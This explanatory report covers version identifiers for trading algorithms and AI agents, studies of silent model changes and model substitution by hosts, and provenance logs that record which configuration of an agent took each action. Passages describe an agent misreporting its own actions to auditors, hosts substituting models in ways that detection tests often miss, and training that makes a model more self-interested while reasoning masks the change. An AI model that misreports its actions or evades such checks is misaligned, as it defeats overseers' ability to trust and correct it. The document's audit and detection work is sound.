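If this trader runs six algorithms, all their orders carry the same ID and the same "N", and neither changes when the trader updates one of the algorithms. Surveillance staff know whom to call but have to ask which algorithm was responsible, as German staff had to before identifiers existed.

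Under the American rules, however, a firm can comply without deciding where one algorithm ends and another begins, a decision that caused most of the trouble in Germany. An American order also leads directly to a person, even when a machine made the decision. In Europe, a firm can fill the execution field with an algorithm instead of a person, and the supervisor then has to ask who was in charge of the algorithm.

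The exchanges can punish a firm for a faulty program without knowing which program it was. National Law Review's *CME Group Warns Market Participants to Supervise Automated Trading Systems* describes a $125,000 fine for a trading firm whose system sent the exchange more than 27,000 resend requests in one day because of a programming error. The firm had broken a general duty to supervise its employees and agents diligently. Exchanges hardly need an identifier for a fault this conspicuous, but they might need one for a subtler fault.

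### The dispute over source code

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, once wanted far more detailed records. In November 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required more trading firms to register and imposed controls and tests on their algorithms. Each firm would also have had to keep a repository of all the source code it used in live trading and record who made each material change, when, and why.

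The EU adopted a similar change log in 2017 but did not require firms to keep the old programs. The American repository would have required this, so an investigator could have read the version in use at the time of a suspicious order, unless the firm was running two versions at once.

The strongest opposition was to regulators' access to source code. The proposal treated the code like a firm's other business records, which the CFTC and the Department of Justice could inspect on request, without a subpoena. Timothy Massad, then the CFTC's chairman, defended the proposal by saying that regulators might need the code to reconstruct a market disruption. If a firm isn't required to keep old code, it can overwrite that evidence, even unintentionally.

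J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who later became chairman, led the opposition. A trading firm's code may be its most valuable property, and a leak could let competitors copy its strategies or hackers exploit them. Giancarlo pointed out that federal agencies had failed to protect their own data. He also objected to the lack of a subpoena requirement, because the recipient of a subpoena can contest it before handing anything over. Firms that rented software from outside suppliers often could not provide the source code because they did not have it.

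The CFTC softened its proposal in November 2016. The revised version would have required either a subpoena or a "special call", a demand that the commissioners had to approve. It also limited the rules to firms trading an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day over six months. Giancarlo still objected, because a special call did not give firms the same chance to contest the demand as a subpoena did.

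The CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in June 2020 and adopted its Electronic Trading Risk Principles that December. These require exchanges to have rules for preventing, detecting and mitigating disruptions from electronic trading, to apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and to notify the CFTC promptly of significant disruptions. Heath Tarbert, then the chairman, argued that detailed rules would soon be out of date and that exchanges were better placed to choose the controls. Commissioner Rostin Behnam dissented because he believed the principles left too much to the exchanges and added little to what they already did.

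The principles do not require anyone to keep old versions of an algorithm. Yet the strongest objections were to handing over the code, and they are weak reasons not to preserve it. A rule could have required firms to store every version and given the CFTC access only by subpoena. The refund shop could likewise store release 14's prompt and settings, but not the model's weights if the developer keeps them secret. Firms that rented trading software faced much the same problem.

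### How an Indian algorithm gets its identifier

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued its first guidelines on algorithmic trading in 2012. The National Stock Exchange (NSE) says its circulars, dating back to 2019, require brokers to tag algorithmic orders with identifiers that it allocates. In February 2025, SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* set out a framework for private investors who use programs to trade through a broker's API, an interface that lets one program send instructions to another.

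Suppose a small software company in India wants to sell a trading strategy to private investors. The exchange must approve the company as an algorithm provider, and a broker must vet it and take it on as an agent. The broker then asks the exchange for permission to use the algorithm. The exchange is responsible for testing the algorithm and issues an identifier, which every order from the algorithm must carry. If the algorithm malfunctions, the exchange can use a kill switch to stop all orders under that identifier. SEBI does not regulate providers as such, so the broker alone must handle investors' complaints.

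Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the provider can use the same identifier at several brokers. This is an advantage over the European design, in which each firm chooses its own code. If twelve brokers offer the provider's strategy and an update goes wrong, NSE can recognise and stop the strategy at all twelve, whereas a European exchange might see twelve apparently unrelated algorithms malfunctioning.

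Providers must also run their strategies on the broker's servers, according to NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). NSE wants the broker to control risk and protect confidential data. The arrangement also lets the broker check that the program it runs is the one the exchange approved, which nobody can do from an order message.

### The order-rate threshold

Investors who write their own algorithms must register them only if they send more than ten orders per second to an exchange. They may share a registered algorithm only with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents. Brokers must monitor the order rate and reject orders above the threshold unless they come from a registered algorithm.

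The broker Angel One explains that orders below the threshold still count as algorithmic but carry a generic identifier. NSE treats every order a client sends through an API as algorithmic, so nobody has to investigate how much a person contributed to it. The generic identifier does little more than mark the order as algorithmic. To trace the order to a client, the broker relies on the client's API key and a static IP address, a fixed internet address registered in advance.

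Ten orders per second is a generous limit. NSE's regular session lasts six and a quarter hours, or 22,500 seconds, so an unregistered program could send 225,000 orders a day. The limit restricts speed, but a slow algorithm with a large account can do more damage than a fast one with a small account. Investors can also try to stay below the limit artificially. In a forum discussion of *A Comprehensive Overview of NSE's New Retail Algo Trading Framework*, one commenter suggested using several accounts or brokers, or adding a one-second delay.

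### Disclosed and undisclosed logic

SEBI distinguishes between white-box algorithms, whose rules users can see, understand and replicate, and black-box algorithms, whose logic users do not know and cannot replicate. An instruction to buy 100 shares every ten minutes until noon would be a white-box algorithm.

A company that offers black-box algorithms must register as a research analyst, a profession that SEBI regulates, and keep a detailed research report on each algorithm. SEBI thus treats selling a black box somewhat like selling investment research. The company only has to confirm to the exchange that the report exists.

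Brokers must ask the exchange to approve "any modification or change" to an approved algorithm. SEBI also told the exchanges to specify when an algorithm needs approval again, which suggests that some changes might not need it. NSE's standards of May 2025 require a new approval when the logic of a client's registered algorithm changes. SEBI's rule is stricter for black boxes, because the provider must register the algorithm as new and write a new report after any change in the logic.

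This comes close to giving each version of a black box its own identifier, at least when the logic changes. SEBI does not say whether retraining changes the logic. If it does, a model that retrains every night would need a new registration each day. An AI agent built on a language model would almost certainly count as a black box, since its users cannot see or replicate how it reaches a decision.

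### Catching inconsistent tags

Under NSE's *Pre-Trade risk controls* (2025), the exchange has compared the flag and the identifier on each order since 4 August 2025. It rejects an order that the broker has flagged as algorithmic if the identifier field contains only a zero, and an order with an identifier if it is flagged as non-algorithmic. Equiduct, by contrast, no longer rejects orders over faulty codes.

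An invented number would pass this check, which only distinguishes zero from other values. NSE separately compares the identifiers with its register and sends each broker a file of mismatches at the end of the day. It fines brokers 10,000 rupees a day (about $110 in late 2025) for the first five instances and 50,000 rupees a day after that.

As in Europe, neither check can detect an order that carries another algorithm's genuine identifier, or an automated order that its sender declares manual. NSE's *Corrigendum to “Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading”* (2025) partly closes the second gap by requiring every order sent through a client's API to carry an algorithmic flag.

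### Postponements and the first year

SEBI wanted the framework to apply from 1 August 2025, but the exchanges issued their detailed instructions only on 22 July. A week later, SEBI postponed the start to 1 October. The exchanges then revised the instructions in the second half of September, and most brokers said they needed more time to change their systems, according to SEBI (2025).

Brokers that were ready started on 1 October. The others had to apply to register at least one strategy by the end of that month, complete further registrations by the end of November, and take part in a mock trading session by 3 January 2026. From 5 January, SEBI barred brokers that missed these deadlines from taking on new retail clients for API trading. The full framework has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026, eight months later than planned. Besides adding identifiers, brokers had to change how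 clients logged in and where programs ran.

Brokers still had reasons to welcome the rules. Zerodha's *A Comprehensive Overview of NSE’s New Retail Algo Trading Framework* quotes the broker as saying that the rules greatly reduced the regulatory risk of offering an API, for which it had charged 2,000 rupees a month.

NSE provisionally approved Stratzy Fintech for black-box algorithms in December 2025 (NSE's *Algo Provider* (2025)) and Modern Algos for both black-box and white-box algorithms in January 2026 (NSE's *Algo Provider* (2026)). On 31 July it approved Futures Unchained, a white-box provider. The duty to register as a research analyst has therefore not kept out all black-box providers. These approvals do not show how long an algorithm waits for its identifier, or whether the identifiers have helped to stop any faulty trading.

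By November, NSE was worried about the exception for investors who write their own programs. It told brokers and providers not to give static IP access to investors who use vendors' ready-made algorithms, in a circular that Akila News' *શેરબજારમાં અલ્ગો ટ્રેડિંગના નિયમો બદલાયા* (2026) dates to 20 November. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reports that NSE warned brokers and providers against classifying ordinary clients as "tech-savvy".

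The misclassification could defeat the identifier. If a vendor's 500 customers all pose as programmers and stay below ten orders per second, the exchange will see 500 home-made algorithms under a generic code instead of one product under its own code. Brokers must now obtain a signed undertaking from each self-programming client or pay 5,000 rupees per client, up to 100,000 rupees. A broker reaches that limit at 20 clients, so if it served all 500 customers without undertakings, it would pay nothing extra for the other 480.

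### Three designs compared

| | Germany and the EU | US futures exchanges | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the code? | The trading firm | The trading firm | The exchange |
| What does it identify? | A decision path in Germany; an algorithm or strategy under EU rules | The person or team operating the system | An approved algorithm, or a generic class below the threshold |
| What triggers a new one? | Changed behaviour in Germany; unclear under EU rules | A new operator | Changed logic for black boxes; other changes need approval but not clearly a new code |
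| Who can read it? | The exchange and supervisors, who ask the firm for a description | The exchange and the CFTC, who ask the operator about the program | The broker and the exchange, which registered the algorithm |
| Who pays? | Mainly firms; exchanges for their own systems | Mainly firms, which need no inventory of algorithms for the code | Brokers and providers, who may charge clients; exchanges for testing and surveillance |

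India's rules provide the most reliable link between a code and a known program, but firms may have to wait for an exchange to approve every correction. SEBI anticipated this problem and told exchanges to set a faster timetable for some types of algorithm, such as those that only execute orders. A shop that discovers on Saturday that its refund agent is overpaying customers could not reasonably wait until Tuesday for permission to fix the prompt. It could restore an approved release immediately if the rules allowed this without a new application.

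For AI agents, the most useful part of the Indian design may be the code that stays the same across brokers. Hundreds of shops may build agents on one developer's model. If each shop names the model version itself, a payment company that sees odd refunds from many shops cannot easily tell that the refunds share a cause. If the developer issued a common code, the company could see the connection, and each shop could still number its own prompts and settings.

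## Experiments on whether a version name fixes behaviour

A code shared by hundreds of shops would help the payment company only if every agent under it ran the same model. Researchers have tested how reliable model names are by sending the same questions to a model under one name at different times, or to several companies that sell access to the same model. They have also kept the model fixed and changed the software and settings around it.

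### Changes behind a stable name

Developers offer a model under two kinds of name. A dated name, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", refers to one snapshot of the weights. An alias, such as "gpt-5", points to whichever snapshot the developer currently recommends, so the snapshot behind it can change without notice.

In an early study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% because the June snapshot almost always answered "not prime". It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same questions rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

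These snapshots had different dates, so the study does not show that behaviour changed under a single dated name. A firm could have traced its agent's new mistakes to the June snapshot if it had logged the date, but not if it had logged only "GPT-4". Random variation does not plausibly explain the fall. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends comparing a model with itself before comparing two versions, and notes that Chen's team found disagreement rates of only 2.8% and 7.0% when it put questions to the same version again.

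Aliases are much less stable. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. All nine developers in the study offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias pointed to.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) illustrates how much a model's behaviour can change under the same name. In long test conversations through OpenAI's API in mid-August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By early October, the ratio had reversed. Kaplan notes that OpenAI could point the name at updated versions. A different team ran the August tests, which might explain part of the difference, but GPT-4o's results stayed about the same between the two rounds.

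In the largest monitoring effort, described in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each of which is one model as served by one company. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The researchers tracked the probabilities for the first token of the reply for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes.

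None of these changes occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although the average rate across all companies would predict about six. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The published weights are fixed, but a company that hosts such a model can compress them or replace the software that runs them. The test cannot distinguish these causes, and Lambda and Nebius, two hosts that the researchers asked, would not give details. The researchers counted only large shifts, so they may have missed smaller ones.

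A shop could run this test itself for about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter returned the probabilities the test requires.

### Testing whether the served model is the named one

A host may also serve a different model from the one it advertises. If the model has open weights, an auditor can run them and compare the answers with the host's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that works as follows:

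1. The auditor chooses 25 prompts, such as the beginnings of Wikipedia passages for the model to continue.
2. The auditor collects about ten answers per prompt from the reference weights and the same number from the endpoint.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. The program averages these counts for pairs within the reference sample (A), for pairs within the endpoint's sample (B), and for pairs with one answer from each (C). The distance between the samples is A + B − 2C.
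5. The program shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates the distance. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the endpoint differs from the reference.

Suppose that two answers from the reference weights agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the endpoint, but an answer from the reference weights and one from the endpoint agree at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both samples came from the same model, all three averages would be close to 12 and the distance would be close to zero.

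In simulations, this test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a difference when the researchers had watermarked a model or quantized it (stored its weights with fewer digits to save memory). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11. A flagged endpoint may still run the same model, because quantization or a wrongly implemented setting can also change the answers.

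More recently, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers with a fingerprinting program, which asks a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Saving money cannot easily explain every case, because four of the eleven matched a larger or newer relative of the advertised model. Zhang and colleagues also tried the program on endpoints whose models they knew. It wrongly flagged 3% of the correctly labelled endpoints and missed 5% of the substitutions, while the test by Gao and colleagues missed 18.67%.

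The fingerprinting program identified the model at all three resellers as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. The program may have been wrong all three times. If it was right, something other than the model's identity more than halved the score, and the version name was not enough to fix the model's behaviour.

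### When such tests lack power

The tests are poor at detecting small differences, or hosts that replace the model only some of the time. The test in *Model Equality Testing* had much less power to detect weights stored in 16-bit instead of 32-bit form. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the same test had a power below 20% against quantized versions of smaller models. For larger models, its power fell to about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate, when the host mixed answers from the genuine model and a substitute.

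*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports higher power against partial substitution. That advantage disappeared when Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, accounted for differences between honest hosts, which choose their own default temperature, system prompt and repetition penalties, often without documenting them. An auditor has to set the threshold above the differences these choices produce to avoid accusing honest hosts. With such a threshold and 200 requests, neither older test ever detected a host that replaced 10% of the answers.

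Mei and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies propose a test that first estimates the host's temperature and then counts the answers that the named model would have been very unlikely to write at that temperature. With 200 requests, the test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints.

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setting, the test had at most a 7% chance of detecting the old release, even when that release wrote a quarter of the answers. This is a serious weakness for checking version tags, because an update that has reached only some of a host's servers would produce this kind of mixture.

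Even a powerful test can only show how an endpoint behaves overall, not which model produced a particular action. If an auditor proves that a host replaces one answer in ten, the named model probably still decided the coat refund, but the auditor cannot confirm that from the test. Outsiders also cannot obtain reference samples from closed weights, so they can only compare an endpoint with the developer's own API or with the endpoint's earlier answers. Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined had terms that restricted benchmarking or could discourage it.

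None of the nine offered a way to verify that the model behind the API was the one described in its safety report. The hosting company Replicate comes closest, because it identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps older versions available. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the software that the hash identifies.

### Why identical requests get different answers

At a temperature of zero, a model always chooses the most probable next token, so the same weights and prompt should produce the same answer. They often don't, because computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 1 if the computer subtracts first but 0 if it adds first, because 100,000,001 has too many digits to be stored exactly. Calculating a token's probability involves very long sums, and the order of addition can affect the last digits.

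That order can depend on other customers' requests, because a server processes several requests together in a batch and its software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. If "approve" and "refuse" are almost equally probable, another customer's request can be enough to change which one ranks higher. The model then builds the rest of its answer on the new word.

*CoRun* (2026) calls a calculation batch-invariant if a request's result doesn't depend on what else is in the batch or on the request's position in it. *Detent* (2026) reports that the standard version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, failed 19 of 24 tests of this property with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 2 of 23 with a Qwen model.

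The choice of serving program can change a model's answers even without batching. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same weights in five serving programs and a reference program, on the same hardware, at temperature zero and with one request at a time. A small DeepSeek reasoning model solved 78.47% of a set of school maths problems in the reference program and 61.87% in Ollama. The two programs gave different answers to more than 360 of the 1,319 problems.

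Most differences were much smaller. Excluding Ollama, the range for that model and test was about five points, and for one Qwen model the range was 0.38 points even with Ollama. Pape and colleagues attribute the differences partly to rounding and partly to default settings that users could correct. A tag that included the serving program and its settings would help an investigator check for both causes.

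Making the answers repeatable used to slow servers considerably. In *LLM-42* (2026), published in January, a batch-invariant method slowed a central calculation by 63%. When one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole server's output fell by 56%. By November, in tests with batches of four, *BlockLock* (2026) had cut the added delay to between 5.4% and 6.9% by keeping the shape of the batch constant. *Detent* added 8% to 11% to the median response time. The experiments used different models and workloads, but they suggest that lost speed is no longer a strong reason to do without repeatability.

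Repeatable answers would let an auditor check a single action. The host could rerun the logged input on the declared version and compare the result with the logged output. A match over several hundred words would be strong evidence that the declared version produced them, but a match on the single word "approve" would prove little because many other models would have produced it too. To run this check, the host would need to have kept the weights, the serving software and suitable hardware.

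### Same weights, different configuration

A prompt can change a model's performance as much as an update does. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an instruction to think step by step raised the March snapshot's accuracy on prime numbers from 59.6% to 84.0%. The same instruction had almost no effect on the June snapshot, which scored 51.0% without it and 51.1% with it. An investigator would therefore need to know both the snapshot and the prompt.

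Memory can have a similarly large effect. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six current models five questions about the American midterm elections. The search tool gave every model the same ten articles per question, and only a short note about the user varied. A note that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. A note about a houseplant had no detectable effect.

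The effect of a note also depended on the model. When the note described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation in 54% of its answers, up from 24% without a note. The three OpenAI models never cited such an article. Each percentage is based on only 50 answers, but the publisher effect appeared in almost every combination of model and publisher.

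The evidence on system prompts is less controlled. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports the scores that Grok 4 gave a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On Grok's website in October 2025, the scores ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later, they were all between 70 and 75, although xAI had announced no new version. The average through the API was 24.8 both times. A post that Elon Musk shared mentioned an update to Grok's system prompts, which would explain why only the website changed, but xAI published no documentation of the update.

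Hagar cites earlier experiments in which agents chose a tool more often after researchers made its description longer or more favourable. Hagar also cites experiments in which an unchanged model performed better with a different program around it. Hagar's own experiment kept the tools and the program fixed, so it does not measure these effects in current models.

Firms often switch off a model's reasoning to save money, and Kaplan tested how this setting affects behaviour. Kaplan trained copies of a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether they had become more self-interested. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked normal until at least three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If a shop tests its refund agent with reasoning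 on and then switches reasoning off during busy periods, the test may not show how the agent behaves with customers at those times.

### The fields a tag needs

These experiments suggest five groups of fields for a version tag and the log behind it.

| Field | Effect of a difference | Who knows the value |
|---|---|---|
| Dated model name or hash of the weights | GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers fell by 33 points between snapshots | The developer, and the shop if it avoids aliases |
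| Host, serving program and numerical precision | A model's maths score varied by up to 16.6 points between programs | The host |
| Prompts, tools and surrounding program | One instruction raised accuracy by 24 points | The shop, except for anything the host adds |
| Reasoning and sampling settings | Reasoning hid the effect of training on advice that was up to three-quarters harmful | The shop, if it sets them itself |
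| Memory supplied to the model | One sentence moved a publisher's citations by 33 to 39 points | The shop, separately for each action |

The shop can include its own prompts, tools and settings in a numbered release, but it has to log the agent's memory for each action. It may have to leave some of the fields about the host blank. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision of the models it served. The shop should also log the model name it requested and the name the provider returned, as Hagar's software does. A difference between them can show that an alias now points to a different model.

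The trace has to record what the version name leaves out. When a model chooses the next step of a process, Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, wants the record to include the model version, the input, the decision rule and the step that followed.

A tag also cannot keep a model available. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until September. After a model's last host withdraws it, its tag remains accurate, but customers can no longer run the model unless its weights are public.

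A tag also cannot show that a new version caused a mistake. Suppose release 13 approves the coat refund 10% of the time and release 14 approves it 30% of the time. The shop would learn almost nothing from rerunning each release once. It would have to run each on the same request perhaps a hundred times, and compare release 13 with itself to see how much the results vary by chance.

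## How version-level records of agent actions are built

A provenance record is a log entry that links an agent's action to the software, inputs and authority behind it. Researchers and engineers have built several systems that could record the model version and configuration behind every action, though most are prototypes or draft standards. These systems show that provenance records are feasible and add little delay, but there is hardly any evidence on whether the records help people find faults sooner.

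### The record of one refund

On Thursday, release 14 of the shop's agent refunded a customer 180 euros for a coat. To record which configuration made the refund, the shop first lists the parts of the release: the model's dated name, the prompt, the tool definitions, the permissions, the sampling settings and the version of the surrounding code. It leaves out the agent's memory and anything else that changes with each customer, such as the name and order number that the software inserts into the prompt.

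The shop's software then calculates a hash of the list. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns text of any length into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same characters, and changing one comma gives completely different ones. The software has to write the list in a fixed format because "temperature 0.2, model X" and "model X, temperature 0.2" describe the same settings but have different hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, solves this problem for its log entries by writing the data in one standard form before hashing.

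The shop stores the list once, under its hash, and puts only the hash on each refund. If the list is 20 kilobytes, copying it into 12,000 refunds would take 240 megabytes a day, while the hashes take less than one megabyte. The shop can keep "release 14" as a short name for the hash.

An operator that stores a hash of a list must also keep the list, because nobody can work out the list from the hash. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), a study of communication between AI agents, illustrates the risk of losing such records. The researchers rebuilt their prompts from recovered templates and confirmed that the hashes matched the stored ones. But they had not archived the exact source code for every run, so no single version of the code fully specified all the runs.

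The entry for the coat might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 8,412 |
| Action | Refund 180 euros for a coat |
| Configuration | Hash of the list for release 14 |
| Model name | The name requested and the name the provider returned |
| Instance | Copy 212 |
| Parent | Hash of the entry in which the complaints agent passed on the case |
| Authority | Customer service department, up to 250 euros |
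| Previous entry | Hash of entry 8,411 |

The "parent" field links agents that work together. Here, another agent read the customer's complaint and asked the refund agent to deal with it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes recording the requesting agent's identity, the hash of its log entry and the limits of the authority it passed on. An investigator can then follow the payment back to the complaint. If the requesting agent belonged to another firm, the investigator would still have to ask that firm for the log entry.

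The last field makes later edits visible. The software includes the previous entry's hash when it calculates the hash of each new entry. If an employee changes 180 euros to 80 in entry 8,412, the entry no longer matches its hash. If the employee recalculates that hash, it no longer matches the copy in entry 8,413. Correcting that copy causes the same mismatch in the next entry, and so on to the end of the log.

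An employee with full access could recalculate all the later hashes too. The *aiAuthZ* design therefore lets the operator store the latest hash outside the system, where nobody can overwrite it. If the shop does this every hour, an employee can secretly rewrite only the entries made since the shop last stored a hash.

Checking a very long chain takes time. The public logs of website security certificates instead use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until one hash covers the whole log. The operator can prove that an entry belongs to the log by supplying only the hashes along one branch. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. At 12,000 entries a day, the shop would take about 18 years to record that many.

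### What existing designs record

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes software that links each release to the people who approved it. In one scenario, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank has to find out which model and prompt were in use and who authorised them. The software automatically adds a log entry when somebody trains, deploys or reconfigures a model, and managers add their approvals and exceptions to the same log. Each entry can include a model ID and a deployment ID, so an investigator can tell apart two releases that ran at the same time if each had its own deployment ID.

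In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) describe software that records how an agent's decisions affect one another. They designed it for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent chooses the settings for each layer. Each decision influences the next, so a mistake in layer 2 could spread through thousands of layers. The software builds a graph linking each decision to the tool, model call, prompt, response and sensor data behind it. A researcher can search the graph backwards for the cause of a mistake and forwards for everything it affected. The shop would need the forward search to undo the work of a bad release.

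The graph uses PROV, a web standard for describing where data came from. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, PROV can describe much of an agent's run. It cannot directly express whether a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim, because that depends on the evidence's content. Souza and colleagues' software records less about versions than their design allows. It logs the model's name and settings for each call, but only an ID and a name for the agent.

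In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) give the agent, the model and the prompt separate version numbers. Their Agent Execution Record, developed at Oracle for an agent that diagnoses computer faults, also lists the people and systems on whose authority the agent acts. The agent itself describes what it did and why, so three independent programs check its account of its actions. One sits between the agent and its tools and copies every request and response, another logs the commands the agent runs, and the third watches for changes to files.

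After each run, another program compares these logs with the agent's account and calculates a fidelity score from 0 to 1. Hidden, invented or misreported actions lower the score. In one type of error that Vispute and Kadam describe, the agent reported searching a system in Montreal when its request had named Ashburn. They have not yet published any scores. None of the three programs monitors calls to the model, so a wrong model or prompt version could go unnoticed even in a run with a perfect score.

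Hagar needed exact records to measure how notes about a user affect a model's choice of sources. Hagar's program, TRACE, uses one fixed release of the software around the model and prevents that software from loading stray instruction files from the researcher's computer. TRACE logs the full text assembled for each model call, the tool definitions, and the model names requested and returned.

Shops are more likely to encounter the requested and returned model names through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data that software records about its own operation. Its list of fields for generative AI, *Gen AI*, gives "gpt-4" as an example of a requested name and "gpt-4-0613" as a returned one. The list has fields for an agent's version and a prompt's name, but none for a prompt's version or a hash of the whole configuration. A shop could put its release number in the agent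 version field.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires software to record the agent's version only if it is available, recommends recording the returned model name, and makes recording the system prompt optional. Two firms could therefore follow the standard and still keep very different records. Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the generative AI part of the standard had no official release as of 21 August 2026.

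| Design | Version details | Protection against false or altered entries | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | Model and deployment IDs, configuration changes, approvals | Hash chain, optional signatures | Working prototype |
| Souza and colleagues | Model name and settings, prompt, agent's ID and name | None described | Demonstration on an imitation of the printer's workflow |
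| Vispute and Kadam | Agent, model and prompt versions | Three independent logs | Early deployment, no published scores |
| Hagar | Both model names, full input, tool definitions | Log independent of the agent | One experiment with 3,000 runs |
| OpenTelemetry | Both model names, agent version if available | No fields for it | Draft standard |

Some proposed logs contain no version details. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) wants an audit trail to record why an agent acted as well as what it did, but the sample code records only the time, session, action and stage of execution, plus the details of any error. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage, whether an action appears in the log, from fidelity, whether the entry contains enough to reconstruct the action. A log like Yu's could include all 12,000 refunds and still not show which ones release 14 made.

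### Measured costs and unmeasured benefits

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement in which a log with chained hashes used about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. If each of the shop's 12,000 refunds produced ten entries, the log would add less than six seconds of computing and about 61 megabytes a day. Scanning an action for problems before the agent carried it out took 8.3 milliseconds, more than 170 times as long, and checks that call a language model take longer still.

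A record that includes the agent's reasons and tool results needs more space. Vispute and Kadam estimate 25 to 130 kilobytes for a stylised ten-step investigation, compared with about 560 kilobytes for a system that saves the agent's entire state after every step. If each refund record took 25 to 130 kilobytes, the shop would need between 0.3 and 1.6 gigabytes a day. That much storage is inexpensive, but the estimates are for one invented case.

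Evidence on benefits is much scarcer. Souza and colleagues show which questions their graph can answer, but they do not compare it with an ordinary log. Ojewale and colleagues call for studies of how auditors and developers use such records. A human study of *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a system for AI-assisted research, comes closer to testing use. One group could question an "audit agent" that traced findings back to the files behind them. This tests whether people benefit from access to the full trace, not from version tags.

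### Finding a faulty prompt's refunds

The benefit of a tag is easiest to calculate for a gradual release. Suppose the shop's agent makes 12,000 refunds evenly over 24 hours, or 500 an hour. For six hours, 10% of the traffic goes to a new prompt that accidentally omits the request for a photograph of the damage. The agent makes 3,000 refunds in those six hours, 300 of them under the faulty prompt.

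If the shop has only timestamps, it has to review all 3,000 refunds, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each. With tags, it can review only the 300, which takes 25 hours. The time saved depends on how much traffic the faulty prompt received. If it had received all of it, the shop would have had to review all 3,000 refunds even with tags.

Tags can also help the shop notice the fault. Suppose 4% of refunds normally lack a photograph, because employees make exceptions, and the faulty prompt raises this to 10%. The number of refunds without a photograph over the six hours would rise from about 120 to 138, which could easily be chance. If the shop sorted the records by tag, however, it would find 30 among the new prompt's 300 refunds instead of the expected 12, a difference very unlikely to be chance.

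### When a shared payment tool is at fault

Now suppose that both prompts are fine, but for six hours the payment tool they share pays 2% of refunds twice. This produces about 60 double payments, 54 under the old prompt and six under the new one. The tags cannot isolate the double payments, because every release used the same tool. But they do show that the error rate is the same under both prompts, so the cause is probably something the releases share.

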